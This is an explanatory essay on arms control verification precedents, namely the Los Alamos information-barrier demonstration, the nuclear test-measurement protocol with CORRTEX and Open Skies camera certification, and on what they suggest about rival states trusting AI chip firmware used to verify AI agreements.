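# Trusting monitoring equipment built by a rival: arms control precedents for AI chip firmware

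## Why is it hard to trust monitoring equipment that a rival has handled?

Arms control verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Some of this needs only eyes or satellites, but much of it depends on instruments such as seismic sensors, cameras and radiation detectors. These often have to work on the territory of the state under inspection, where its people have access to them. One side can end up relying on a device that the other side built, supplied or looked after. States have dealt with this problem since the Cold War, mostly over nuclear weapons. It would come up again if rivals such as the United States and China agreed to limits on artificial intelligence (AI) and used the chips in each other's data centres to check them.

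### A detector that must keep a secret

On 16 August 2000 a Russian delegation came to Los Alamos National Laboratory to watch an American machine examine the plutonium core, or pit, of an American nuclear weapon. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the machine tested six properties: the presence of plutonium, the ratio of its isotopes, whether its mass exceeded a threshold, the absence of oxide, the age of the material and its symmetry. The machine confirmed that the pit had the characteristics the Americans had declared, and it released no classified information. Another account, *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, adds that the Russians picked a sample of plutonium oxide for a repeat measurement and saw that the machine would shut down if anyone tried to break into it. Afterwards they could approach the equipment and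 question the experts.

Older treaties had mostly avoided the need for such machines. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, dealt with missiles and bombers, so inspectors could verify it with tape measures, plumb bobs, satellites and direct observation, according to *Technology R&D for Arms Control* (2001), from the US Energy Department's Office of Nonproliferation Research and Engineering. To verify limits on warheads themselves, an inspector has to find out whether a closed container holds a warhead, a component or something else. Radiation passing through the container wall can settle that, but it can also reveal the warhead's design.

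No treaty depended on the Los Alamos demonstration. Had it been a real inspection, the Russians would have received passing results from a machine that Americans had designed, built and operated in their own laboratory. They could not have distinguished those results from the results of a machine rigged to pass everything.

### Two jobs that get in each other's way

In arms control, the host is the party whose site or weapons are inspected, and the monitor is the party that inspects them. Through certification, the host gains confidence that a device is safe to use in its facility and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. Through authentication, the monitor gains confidence that the device and its data report the truth. Brotz defines the terms roughly this way in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, and Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues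 in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, presented much the same definitions at a joint US–Chinese meeting in Beijing.

In arms control, "authentication" covers the monitoring equipment as well as the data it produces. Cryptographers use the word more narrowly, for proving where a message came from and that nobody altered it. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also tended to reserve the word for checking data.

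Monitoring equipment must protect the host's secrets and give the monitor results it can trust, and meeting either requirement alone is fairly easy. *Information Barriers and Authentication* (MacArthur and Wolford, 2001) considers each separately. If only secrecy mattered, the host could restrict access to the device. If only trustworthy results mattered, the monitor could watch the raw detector signals and every intermediate result, as inspectors already do with unclassified plutonium. But restricting access gives the monitor no basis for trusting the results, and letting it see all the data reveals the weapon design.

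The conflict is sharpest just before the equipment is used. Suppose the monitor's engineers examine a detector in private, find nothing wrong and hand it to the host. The host's engineers then want to inspect it in private too, in case it contains a hidden transmitter. After that, the monitor can place little reliance on its own examination, because the host could have changed anything in the meantime. If the monitor takes the detector back for a second inspection, the host has to start again. Only one party can have the last private inspection, and MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, expect both to insist on it.

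The host needs total confidence that its secrets are safe, while the monitor needs only "appropriate" confidence in the readings. MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why the balance between them is more even than this difference suggests. Most agreements are reciprocal, so the host will later be the monitor and has a reason not to demand too much. Either party can also veto the design. Their argument assumes that both states want the agreement to work and sets aside the case of a party that is not committed to it, which is a major limitation when the states are rivals.

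### Who was last alone with the device

Brotz judges a device by who last had sole control of it, rather than by who built it. If the host buys an ordinary commercial instrument and has it waiting when the inspectors arrive, the instrument counts as host-provided, whatever its brand, because the host has had the time and privacy to alter it. By the same logic, a machine from the host's own factory becomes less worrying to the monitor if the monitor has since had sole control of it in a laboratory for a month, but the host then has reason to worry that the monitor altered it.

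When the inspected item is secret, the usual expectation is that the host will supply the equipment. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, called this the most likely scenario because it gives the host the most control over its classified information. It also leaves the monitor with nearly all the difficulty. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, judge that host supply makes certification relatively straightforward but authentication "extremely difficult", partly because the monitor may have to check the equipment in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools.

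When the IAEA inspects civil nuclear material, it mostly designs, builds and authenticates its own instruments, then gives the host a chance to certify them. Philippe and colleagues think this could be made to work for warheads too, and they sketch a single-use device. The monitor brings a detector that can output only pass or fail. The host takes custody of it in the monitor's presence, runs the measurements while the monitor watches, and commits to the results, which means fixing them so that it cannot change them later, without yet revealing them. The host then owns the detector and may test it to destruction. It releases the results only once it is satisfied that the detector worked only as agreed. Information could still leak, because over many measurements a rigged detector could use its pattern of passes and fails to answer a question the host never agreed to. The scheme is a protocol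 on paper, and Philippe and colleagues claim only that it could work in theory.

A third arrangement is joint construction, in which both parties agree on every part of the design and each keeps an identical reference copy. Britain and Norway attempted this in a project that began in 2007. Joint construction keeps either side from controlling the design, but someone could still tamper with the detector while it is stored before an inspection. Under the 2012 Los Alamos proposal, the monitor therefore chooses at random among several copies, taking one away to examine and using another for the measurement.

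A fourth option, commercial equipment, seems more neutral than it is. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, recommends "blind buys", which are anonymous purchases of hardware and software, including the compilers that turn source code into a running program. Anonymity makes it hard for a supplier to doctor a unit for a particular customer, but it protects only the purchase. Once one party stores the equipment alone, it counts as that party's equipment under Brotz's rule.

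### The information barrier and the black box

The machine at Los Alamos was an example of an information barrier, which is hardware and procedures that take in secret measurements and release only an agreed result. The detectors and computers sit inside a shielded enclosure. The computers calculate a property such as the mass of plutonium and compare it with an unclassified threshold that both parties have agreed. A green light outside the enclosure shows that the mass is above the threshold, and a red light shows that it is below. Kouzes and Fuller also describe a "security watchdog" that shuts the system down and purges all data if, for instance, someone opens it with a classified item present. They add that the enclosure blocks incoming signals, so the host cannot easily use a radio signal to make the machine start cheating.

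A barrier of this kind hides only the data from the monitor, who may in principle know every circuit and every line of code. Both parties therefore object to black boxes, meaning any element of the design that the other party cannot see through and fully understand. MacArthur and colleagues, who give this definition, would forbid black boxes from either the host or the monitor. In the slides for the same talk, they add "no secret keys" to the demands on each side.

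An open design does not prove that the machine in the room was built to it. In particular, the machine could contain a hidden switch, a feature that makes it work correctly under test and then give altered results in use. Tolk warns that performance testing will not find one. A monitor could test a detector on known radioactive sources all week and get the right answer every time, because the switch responds only to a trigger the monitor has not thought of, such as a date or a container placed at an odd angle. So the monitor has to inspect the parts and the code. Even then, according to Kouzes and colleagues, its confidence can approach 100% but never reach it, however much it spends.

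The monitoring party may also lose its chance to inspect the equipment. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998) noted in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* that, with a simple barrier, everybody may examine the equipment before the measurement, but once it has been near a secret object, the equipment itself counts as secret, even after the object is removed. They wanted as many components as possible to be "reversible", meaning that they could be inspected again afterward, but doubted that a whole system could be.

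Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that thirty years of research had produced no viable system, meaning one that a host would let measure classified items and whose results an inspector would trust with high confidence. The Los Alamos machine had met the first requirement. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics. Their remedy was a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, few enough for people to have mapped every one, whereas current processors have billions.

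### What changes when the device is an AI chip

AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for training and running AI models, are at the far end of that scale. A large data centre may hold tens of thousands of them. Each one depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls functions such as power, memory and communication with the rest of the machine. The manufacturer can replace the firmware with an update, so a chip inspected in March may behave differently in April even though the silicon hasn't changed.

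Manufacturers use digital signatures to stop unauthorized people from writing that update. The manufacturer condenses the firmware into a short fingerprint and uses a secret number, the signing key, to produce a signature from it. The chip carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. When the power comes on, a small part of the chip called the root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and lets it run only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next, and so on. If someone has tampered with the root of trust, none of the later checks can be trusted. Even a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key approved this exact file, which may still contain a hidden switch.

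Normally the manufacturer alone decides which firmware to sign. Under joint governance, both states would have to approve each version, and the chips covered by the agreement would run only approved versions. No two states have such an arrangement, but the idea of shared access is old. In 1998 MacArthur and colleagues suggested that the software in an information barrier might require a two-person login, with one password or key from the host and one from the inspector. A signing key held by a single party is the kind of secret that the 2012 slides would have banned.

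Someone has to reach a radiation detector to tamper with it, but whoever holds the signing keys for a chip's firmware and can deliver an update can alter the chip from another continent, years after handing it over. Meanwhile, the host keeps the chip in its own building and can attack the hardware at any time. Each side could therefore reasonably claim that the other was the last to have unsupervised access to the chip.

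The monitor fears false reports. A chip might record a permitted job while the host trains a forbidden model on it. The host fears espionage, such as firmware that copies out the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It also fears sabotage, which is a more serious risk for an AI accelerator than for a warhead detector. A detector stands beside the warhead it measures, and if it breaks, an inspection fails. An accelerator does the host's own work, so a hostile update could slow, corrupt or stop that work. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both host and monitor, so each has both sets of fears.

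A chip's nationality is not enough to tell whether a rival can trust it. An American-designed accelerator comes from the monitor's country when it is in a Chinese data centre, and from the host's country when it is in an American data centre open to Chinese inspectors. The host has possession of it in both cases. The useful questions about any earlier case are therefore who built the device, who had to rely on it, and who was last alone with it. The Americans built the machine at Los Alamos and were last alone with it, and the Russians would have had to rely on it in a real inspection.

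## How did the United States and the Soviet Union measure each other's nuclear tests?

At the nuclear test sites, the visitors brought their own measuring equipment, whereas at Los Alamos they had to decide whether to trust a machine the host had built. Under rules that the United States and the Soviet Union completed in 1990, American engineers could run cables into the ground about 11 metres from a Soviet nuclear device, connect them to American recorders and measure the explosion. Soviet engineers could do the same in Nevada. The visitors had little trouble trusting their own instruments, but the host feared that the measurements would reveal how the weapon worked as well as how powerful it was.

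### The quarrel over 150 kilotons

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, barred both countries from underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty for more than a decade, though both said they were complying with it. During that time, each monitored the other's tests mainly with seismometers outside the other's borders.

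As van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain, a seismic estimate takes two steps. Seismologists average the magnitude of the waves recorded at many stations, then convert it to a yield with a formula of this kind:

M = a + b log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants fitted to past explosions of known yield. Most of the argument was about the bias correction. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, and the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the same explosion looks larger in Kazakhstan. The American constants came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the ground weakens the waves about as much as it does in Nevada. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

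*Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports that the US State Department claimed an uncertainty of about a factor of two in yield estimates for Soviet tests near the 150-kiloton limit. This meant that 95 out of 100 estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration said this was too imprecise for effective verification, and the US government described Soviet violations as "likely".

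Lamb points out that, by the State Department's own figure, a single 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and two such tests had one chance in 1,600 of both appearing legal. He expected the best seismic methods to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and to 1.3 once the Soviet site was properly calibrated. Even after the best available bias correction, estimates for a few Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine found that all of them fell within the scatter expected if every test had been legal.

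From 1983 the administration nevertheless pressed for routine measurements on the test site itself.

### Reading the yield from a crushed cable

An underground nuclear explosion sends out a shock wave so strong that nearby rock behaves like a fluid. A larger explosion drives a faster wave. Hydrodynamic methods work out the yield from the wave's early motion, and the American version was CORRTEX.

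For CORRTEX, engineers lower a long cable into a satellite hole drilled beside the hole that holds the nuclear device. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable. The shock wave first crushes the cable at the point nearest the explosion, then moves up it. Each pulse reflects off the crushed point, so its round trip gets shorter as the wave advances, and the recorder can track the wave's position.

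In Lamb's simplified model, the speed of the wave depends on distance in this way:

D = A × (1 + (T/R)^1.5)

D is the speed of the wave front and R is its distance from the explosion. A is a constant for the rock, about 2.8 kilometres per second in granite. T is a distance proportional to the cube root of the yield, about 20 metres for 150 kilotons in granite. With these values, the wave front 11 metres from the explosion is moving at about 9.7 kilometres per second if the yield is 150 kilotons, and about 12.5 kilometres per second if it is 300 kilotons.

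The yield estimate also depends on the rock. In wet tuff, a volcanic rock, A is only 1.45 and T for 150 kilotons is 37 metres. The model gives similar speeds in granite and tuff near the explosion, but at 40 metres it gives about 3.8 kilometres per second in granite and 2.7 in tuff. An analyst who is wrong about the rock, or about the distance between the two holes, will therefore be wrong about the yield. Lamb rejected claims in congressional hearings that the method was "direct" in a way that seismology was not, or that it was inherently unbiased, since both methods measure a signal after it has travelled through rock.

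CORRTEX's advantage was that it measured the explosion from close by, but this also made it intrusive. The nuclear device gives off radiation and an electromagnetic pulse before the shock wave reaches the cable. Unlike a seismometer thousands of kilometres away, a cable a few metres away can pick up that pulse, which may carry information about the weapon.

### Two explosions in 1988

In April 1986, President Reagan invited Soviet observers to a Nevada test to see CORRTEX in use, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted the United States to do the same. It resumed testing in February 1987. That December, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to design a Joint Verification Experiment, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow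 the following May.

The two countries planned one explosion at each side's test site, each between 100 and 150 kilotons. Both sides would measure both explosions, using hydrodynamic equipment at the test site and seismometers far away, and share the data. Technicians had been working together in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviet team brought its own instrument trailer. The Nevada test, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988 and had a yield of about 140 kilotons.

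The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. According to Soviet press reports translated in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a US government digest of foreign media, the American delegation had 46 experts and the device was placed 642 metres deep. The newspaper Izvestiya reported that American specialists had been at the site since April and had drilled two holes, a main one and a subsidiary one, and installed their sensors.

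The White House announced on the day of the explosion that the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness and "nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use, according to a second statement in the Reagan Library (1988). An announcement made that soon is very unlikely to have rested on a careful comparison of the two methods. The host, rather than the monitor, was also the proper judge of whether the equipment was intrusive. Before the explosion, Izvestiya had given the Soviet view that distant seismology was reliable enough and that CORRTEX cost far more and needed extra preparation.

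The experiment did show that each country would let the other's weapon scientists install equipment beside a live nuclear device. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the confidence built at the two sites with making ratification possible. It quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was getting to know the American physicists, rather than any monitoring procedure. These are fond recollections by people who then worked together for years. The practical rehearsal mattered too. In UNLV's *Interview with Nick Aquilina* (2004), a veteran of the Nevada site recalled that diplomats often proposed or insisted on measures that the people running a test could not carry out.

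### Inspecting the equipment before the test

The two governments used this experience to write a long new protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. Under the 1990 Protocol, the monitoring country (the "Verifying Party") could make hydrodynamic measurements of any test by the host (the "Testing Party") with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. In years with few tests that large, it could also measure one or two smaller ones.

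The host first examined the equipment well before any particular test. At least a week before delivery, the monitor had to send a complete inventory with operating instructions, electrical diagrams and block diagrams, which show how the parts connect. The host could then inspect every component. It had 45 days to state in writing what it approved and what it found unacceptable, and 50 days to return everything in its original condition. It could object on grounds of intrusiveness, safety, security or containment (keeping radioactive material underground). The monitor could alter the parts the host rejected and submit them again.

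This approval covered the design, but it did not show that the recorder arriving six months later would match it. The negotiators used duplicates so that the host could check the equipment without being the last to inspect the working set in private.

For each test, the monitor shipped two identical sets of the main measuring equipment (sensing cables, recording and command facilities, and timing devices) in sealed containers. At the point of entry, the host chose one set for use and added its own seals to the monitor's. It opened the other set in front of the monitor's staff and could then examine it alone for up to 30 days. If the monitor had tampered with one set and could not predict the host's choice, there was an even chance that the host would examine the tampered set.

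The set chosen for use stayed closed. The host transported it to the test site, but the monitor's staff could travel with it and check their seals, and each side removed its own seals while the other watched. Each side had therefore inspected different equipment in private, and the monitor was still the last to have been alone with the set that would take the measurement.

The rules for the cables that went down the satellite hole were stricter. The host unsealed both sets under observation, pooled the pieces, divided them at random into two new sets and chose one. During its inspection, it could cut up to 150 metres of cable from the set it did not choose. It could also pressure-test samples, because radioactive gas might escape to the surface through a cable. If the monitor's cables were unsuitable, the monitor could ask for replacements, which the host had to deliver within two days. The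 monitor would then have relied on a part from the host, although a plain cable has fewer places to hide something than a recorder does.

For less critical items, such as surface cables and calibration gear, the monitor could send a single set. The host could examine it in private for up to 30 days before handing it over, and the monitor's team leader then had five days to certify that it worked or report damage. Sending one set saved the monitor money, but it meant that the host was the last to handle the equipment in private.

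### Controls at the test hole

For an ordinary test in a single hole, the monitor could have up to 35 people on site at a time. The host's crew drilled the satellite hole, but the monitor's staff could survey it and the test hole, take rock samples from up to ten depths in each measurement zone, and watch the crew fill both holes in. This gave the monitor independent evidence about the ground the signal would travel through, even though the host controlled that ground.

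On arrival, the monitor gave the host a block diagram of its equipment and pointed out any changes from the approved version. It had to announce further changes at least two days before the final dry run. The host had one day to reject any change that conflicted with its requirements on intrusiveness, containment, safety or security, and had to give specific reasons in writing. Changes stood unless the host objected. An objection required the monitor to return to the approved layout, so the host could block late changes but could not use this rule to reopen the whole design.

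Every cable between the satellite hole and the monitor's recorder had an anti-intrusiveness device, which was meant to interrupt any signal unrelated to measuring the yield. The host supplied a type that both sides had approved, and the monitor's staff installed it while the host's staff watched. Until the final dry run, both sides could test the device, but neither could touch it unobserved. When everyone left the area before the explosion, the host took sole control of the anti-intrusiveness device's trigger. The Protocol does not describe the circuit, but it provides for monitoring the "interval of interruption", which suggests a switch that cut the line while the weapon's own signals were passing and restored it in time for the shock wave.

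The device served a similar purpose to the information barriers described earlier, but here the host supplied and triggered the filter, while the monitor owned the recorder behind it. The most obvious abuse would be for the host to keep the line cut for too long. The rules forbade interference with the data needed for the measurement, and the host had to put terminal equipment in the monitor's recording facility that tracked the interruption. Cutting the line could destroy a reading, which the monitor would notice, but it could not on its own make a 200-kiloton explosion look like a 140-kiloton one.

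The monitor could get the time of the explosion from two sources. It could take a signal from the electromagnetic pulse in its own cables, using a trigger conditioner that both sides had approved. The host could watch this device and record its signal but could not intervene, and once the device was in place, neither side could access it without the other. The host also had to provide, on request, an electrical pulse marking the moment of the explosion to within a millionth of a second. The host alone generated that pulse, so a monitor that used both signals could check the host's timing against its own.

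Before the test, both sides kept seals on the doors of the monitoring side's recording and command facilities whenever its staff were away. Two people from the host could join the staff in each recording facility for the last two hours before the final dry run, and again before the evacuation, to confirm that the equipment matched the agreed layout. Everyone then had to leave together. The monitoring side removed its spare parts and maintenance gear before the explosion, which left less unexplained hardware near the cables. From then on, it watched the area by closed-circuit television and checked its equipment electrically from the command post.

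The monitor had to rely on the host's staff to take photographs, usually with the host's cameras. The monitor's staff said which photographs they wanted and could ask for retakes. The Protocol limited the resulting delay to two hours for each operation.

### What the monitor could take home

After the explosion, the two sides went back in together. The monitor's staff recovered the recordings and made two identical copies. The host picked one, and the other was the only recording of the explosion that the monitor kept. For digital recordings, the monitor had to describe the format and the computer program in advance so that the host could read its copy. The host therefore knew exactly which data the monitor was keeping. Because the host also chose which copy to take, the monitor could not safely hide extra information in just one of them.

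The used equipment might still have contained secrets, so the monitor's staff lost access to their facilities and the host could examine the instruments alone for 30 days. The host could keep up to 150 metres of the surface data cables. It then had to return the rest in the condition in which it had received it, although the Protocol did not count erasing the memories as damage. The monitor already had its results by then, so tampering could no longer change them.

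Reusing equipment brought back the risk of tampering. The monitor could store equipment in the host's country, under the host's protection, for a later test. The host then gave up its right to inspect that equipment again until after the next use, but the monitor would be relying on instruments that the host had already inspected in private and then kept in storage. The monitor could insist on examining and packing the equipment itself before it went into storage. It was also free to store nothing and ship two new sets for every test.

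### How much the rules were used

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and its companion on peaceful nuclear explosions both came into force on 11 December 1990, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976). The new verification rights applied only to tests at least 200 days later, from 29 June 1991. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, so the United States never had a Soviet explosion to measure under these rules. American testing continued until September 1992, which gave the Soviet Union, and later Russia, about fifteen months in which to measure American tests.

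Soviet scientists used their new rights at least once. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas*, they spent several weeks in Nevada in the summer of 1991 monitoring preparations for a test called Hoya, but were not there when it went off that September after weather delays. Their absence suggests they were using on-site inspection, a lighter option in which monitors check the rock and watch the device go into the ground but do not measure the shock wave. If so, their visit tested few of the rules for recorders and anti-intrusiveness devices.

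Two explosions in 1988 showed that rivals could operate measuring equipment at each other's test sites, and both governments then accepted the equipment rules as binding law. But the rules were rarely used, and no known case shows how well they would have worked against a party determined to plant a hidden sensor or spoil a measurement.

### Was any of it necessary?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the whole apparatus was designed to solve the wrong problem, because seismology was good enough to police the 150-kiloton limit and American officials exaggerated its uncertainties so that they could go on testing. The original treaty also required each side, after ratification, to hand over yields and other data for two tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have improved seismic estimates. The United States did not seek ratification, so that exchange did not happen until June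 1988. Van der Vink and Paine were both critics of American testing policy, but Lamb's error figures support their technical case, since with errors of that size a programme of tests at twice the legal limit would have been very hard to hide from seismometers.

The best reply is that on-site measurements can make distant ones more accurate. Once the monitor has measured an explosion from 11 metres away, it can compare the result with the seismic signal and correct the formula it uses to estimate yields at that site. The negotiators wrote this into the Protocol, which gives "improving its national technical means" as one reason for the extra measurements in years with few large tests. A data exchange could serve the same purpose, but the monitor would have to rely on yields reported by the host. The need for calibration therefore justifies occasional CORRTEX measurements, but it is a weaker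 argument for the routine use that the Reagan administration wanted.

The negotiators also provided for seismic monitoring. Each country named three of its own seismic stations, including Tulsa in Oklahoma and Obninsk in Russia, where up to five people from the other side could install their own sensors for a test. The host could still examine the equipment and received a copy of all the data. The monitoring side could lock and seal its vaults and fit tamper detectors. The equipment had no anti-intrusiveness device because a seismometer that far from the test had no weapon signals to intercept. The monitoring staff stayed with the instruments until after the test, so they did not need the cryptographic signatures that an unattended sensor would require.

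## How did Open Skies members come to accept one another's aircraft and cameras?

For the nuclear tests, two governments vetted each other's recorders for one explosion at a time. Under the Open Skies Treaty, dozens of governments had to accept one another's aircraft and cameras for flights over whole countries, year after year. The host could also require the monitoring country to use the host's own plane, a right the nuclear test rules did not give.

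Under the *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military bases, airfields and anything else in the open. President Eisenhower proposed a similar arrangement to the Soviet Union in 1955, without success, and President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. Twenty-six states signed the treaty, starting in March 1992, but it came into force only on 1 January 2002. Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 for Germany (Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues, *Open Skies*, 2004). The observing member gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and submits its route at least 24 hours before the flight. It may observe any point in the country, but the aircraft must stay ten kilometres from the border with any non-member.

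### What the cameras could see

The negotiators wanted images good enough to tell a tank from a truck, but not good enough to show what gun the tank carried. Western governments proposed a wide range of sensors. The Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a resolution of ten metres. They settled on four types:

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
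| Film camera | 30 centimetres | Types of vehicle, in daylight |
| Video camera | 30 centimetres | Similar detail, with a live display on board |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimetres | Differences in temperature, by day or night |
| Imaging radar | 3 metres | Large structures, through cloud or darkness |

Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members, so a suspicious government could buy the same model and study it. The treaty banned almost all other collection of electronic signals on board. Each sensor also needed a cover or other disabling device that people could remove or operate only from outside the aircraft, which stopped the crew from taking pictures on the way to the agreed starting point. Dunay and colleagues add that the crew could check on a live display that a sensor was working, but could not transmit the images to the ground, where someone might have used them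 to aim an attack.

### Flying in the host's plane

The Soviet military feared that other states would hide prohibited sensors in their aircraft. In October 1990 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed that the Soviet Union would open its entire territory to flights. In return, the country being overflown could supply the aircraft, an arrangement diplomats called the taxi option.

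The taxi option protected the host from hidden sensors, but the monitor now had to rely on cameras that its rival had installed and maintained. A host could fit a poor camera or leave one out. The United States and others therefore insisted that a taxi aircraft carry every permitted type of sensor, each working at the highest resolution the treaty allowed. The treaty also set a minimum standard for radar. By one method of measurement, no radar was allowed to distinguish objects less than five metres apart, but a taxi aircraft's radar had to distinguish objects six metres apart.

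The monitor could inspect the sensors before take-off and put two representatives and an interpreter on board, plus one representative for each sensor control station. If the monitor brought its own aircraft instead, the host could inspect it and send a similar team. In both cases, either side could ask for a pass over a calibration target, a pattern of painted bars near the airfield, to confirm that the sensors performed as agreed. The host also supplied the target, but a painted pattern is much easier to check than a camera.

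Russia used the taxi option for most, but not all, flights over its territory. In July 2002 it announced that it would not normally supply aircraft for flights starting from Ulan-Ude in Siberia, and in 2002 and 2003 it let France, Britain and the United States each bring their own aircraft for a flight starting near Moscow. Dunay and colleagues give financial, logistical and technical reasons for the Siberian decision. Russia's only certified aircraft at the time had a medium range, and a host that supplied the plane had to pay for operating it. Such practical concerns sometimes outweighed the fear of hidden sensors that had shaped the treaty.

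### Turning a resolution limit into a height

A camera captures finer detail at a lower height. Members could therefore enforce the 30-centimetre resolution limit by setting a minimum height for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter, and checking that the aircraft stayed above it.

Members first had to agree on what a resolution of 30 centimetres meant. The treaty defines resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground look separate. Before the signing, the negotiators could not agree on how to verify it, so they left the matter to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, a body in Vienna on which all members sit. In 1992 the commission decided to measure resolution by the width of a single black bar in a striped target. Photographic specialists usually count the bar and the gap beside it together, which would make the same resolution 60 centimetres, so the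 images would be about half as sharp as many participants had expected.

The German calibration target had 19 pairs of black bars on a white background. The widest bars measured 50 centimetres and the narrowest 6.25, with each pair about 11% narrower than the one before. Two large panels, one black and one white, showed how much contrast the camera had recorded. During certification the aircraft flew over the target at least five times. Ten inspectors from different countries then looked at the negatives through a magnifier, and each named the narrowest pair they could still see as two separate bars. The organisers discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the other eight.

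For each pass, they calculated a height from this formula:

height = H × (30/L) × (0.4/K)^0.45

H is the height of the aircraft during the pass, and L is the resolution in centimetres that the inspectors measured. K is the contrast between the panels on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.4 is the agreed standard. The average over all the passes became the minimum height.

Suppose an aircraft passes over the target at 2,000 metres, the inspectors can separate bars 25 centimetres wide, and the contrast is the standard 0.4. The camera is too sharp for that height, so the formula gives a height of 2,400 metres instead. If the contrast had been 0.5, the bars would have been easier to see than under standard conditions, and the formula would give about 2,170 metres.

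The formula's result was approximate. Haze could affect it, and in practice members accepted resolutions from 25 to 35 centimetres. At a trial in 2001, a German and a French target gave minimum heights that differed by 20% because their bars were spaced differently. Members could tolerate such errors because the limit was meant to rule out detailed reconnaissance, and a picture with a resolution of 27 centimetres would reveal little more than one with 30.

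Inspectors could measure a camera's performance without understanding how it worked inside. Such a test can miss a hidden switch, as Tolk warned about radiation detectors, but Open Skies made a switch in the approved camera less useful. The host country had people on board to monitor the altitude, and it received a copy of the images, so it would have seen any that were sharper than allowed. Only a search of the aircraft could have found a second, concealed camera, because its pictures would not have been in the shared set.

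### Ten years of practice

The Russian military feared espionage and opposed ratification, and the Russian parliament and President Boris Yeltsin were also deadlocked over other matters. The members used the delay to carry out nearly 400 trial flights. They also practised certification, which the treaty required before any type of aircraft could make an observation flight.

Germany held one of the most thorough rehearsals near Cologne in June 1997. It had sent out the documents in English and Russian four weeks earlier. Forty observers from 20 countries took turns at the aircraft, the calibration target and the film laboratory. They checked the target's contrast with a hand-held light meter. They could inspect the aircraft by any method that did not damage it, and question the maintenance team and the company that had refitted it. Technicians developed the film overnight while observers watched.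 The observers approved all 24 combinations of camera, film, filter and height, but the aircraft was lost in an accident three months later.

From 1996 Russia was more accommodating in the commission. Members agreed that a state could work out its minimum heights in advance and have the inspectors confirm them, which shortened the real certifications considerably. Bulgaria, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine, Britain, the United States and a group of states sharing one set of cameras passed certification between April and July 2002. Observation flights under the quotas began on 1 August.

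Certification covered all aircraft of the same type with the same set of sensors, but a state had to present only one of them. Members therefore had less assurance about the rest than a host had under the nuclear test rules, which let it choose a duplicate and take it apart. If a member later suspected that an aircraft no longer matched the approved version, it could demand a demonstration flight and take the dispute to the commission.

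Sharing images also helped members accept the equipment. The Soviet Union had insisted on equal access from the beginning. Any member could buy copies of the pictures from any flight, so a state without satellites could see what the United States or Russia had seen.

### From negatives to software

With film, both sides can watch a technician develop the negative and can then hold it up to the light themselves. A digital camera uses software to turn the sensor's data into a picture. In principle, that software could sharpen or retouch an image, or keep an extra copy, without anyone on the aircraft noticing.

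The treaty let the commission approve improved sensors without a formal amendment. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer, 2019) reports that intensive work on digital cameras began in 2006 and that the commission eventually admitted them as video cameras. A US compliance report reproduced by the blog Vessel of Interest (2016) mentions five further decisions in March and April 2015, after a year of American work to address the concerns of US agencies and other members.

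Certifying digital sensors took five steps. The owner first made its own test flights to find the right heights, then submitted extensive documents on the sensors and the processing software. Next it demonstrated the procedures to other members, held a meeting to settle any remaining questions, and repeated the measurements at the certification event.

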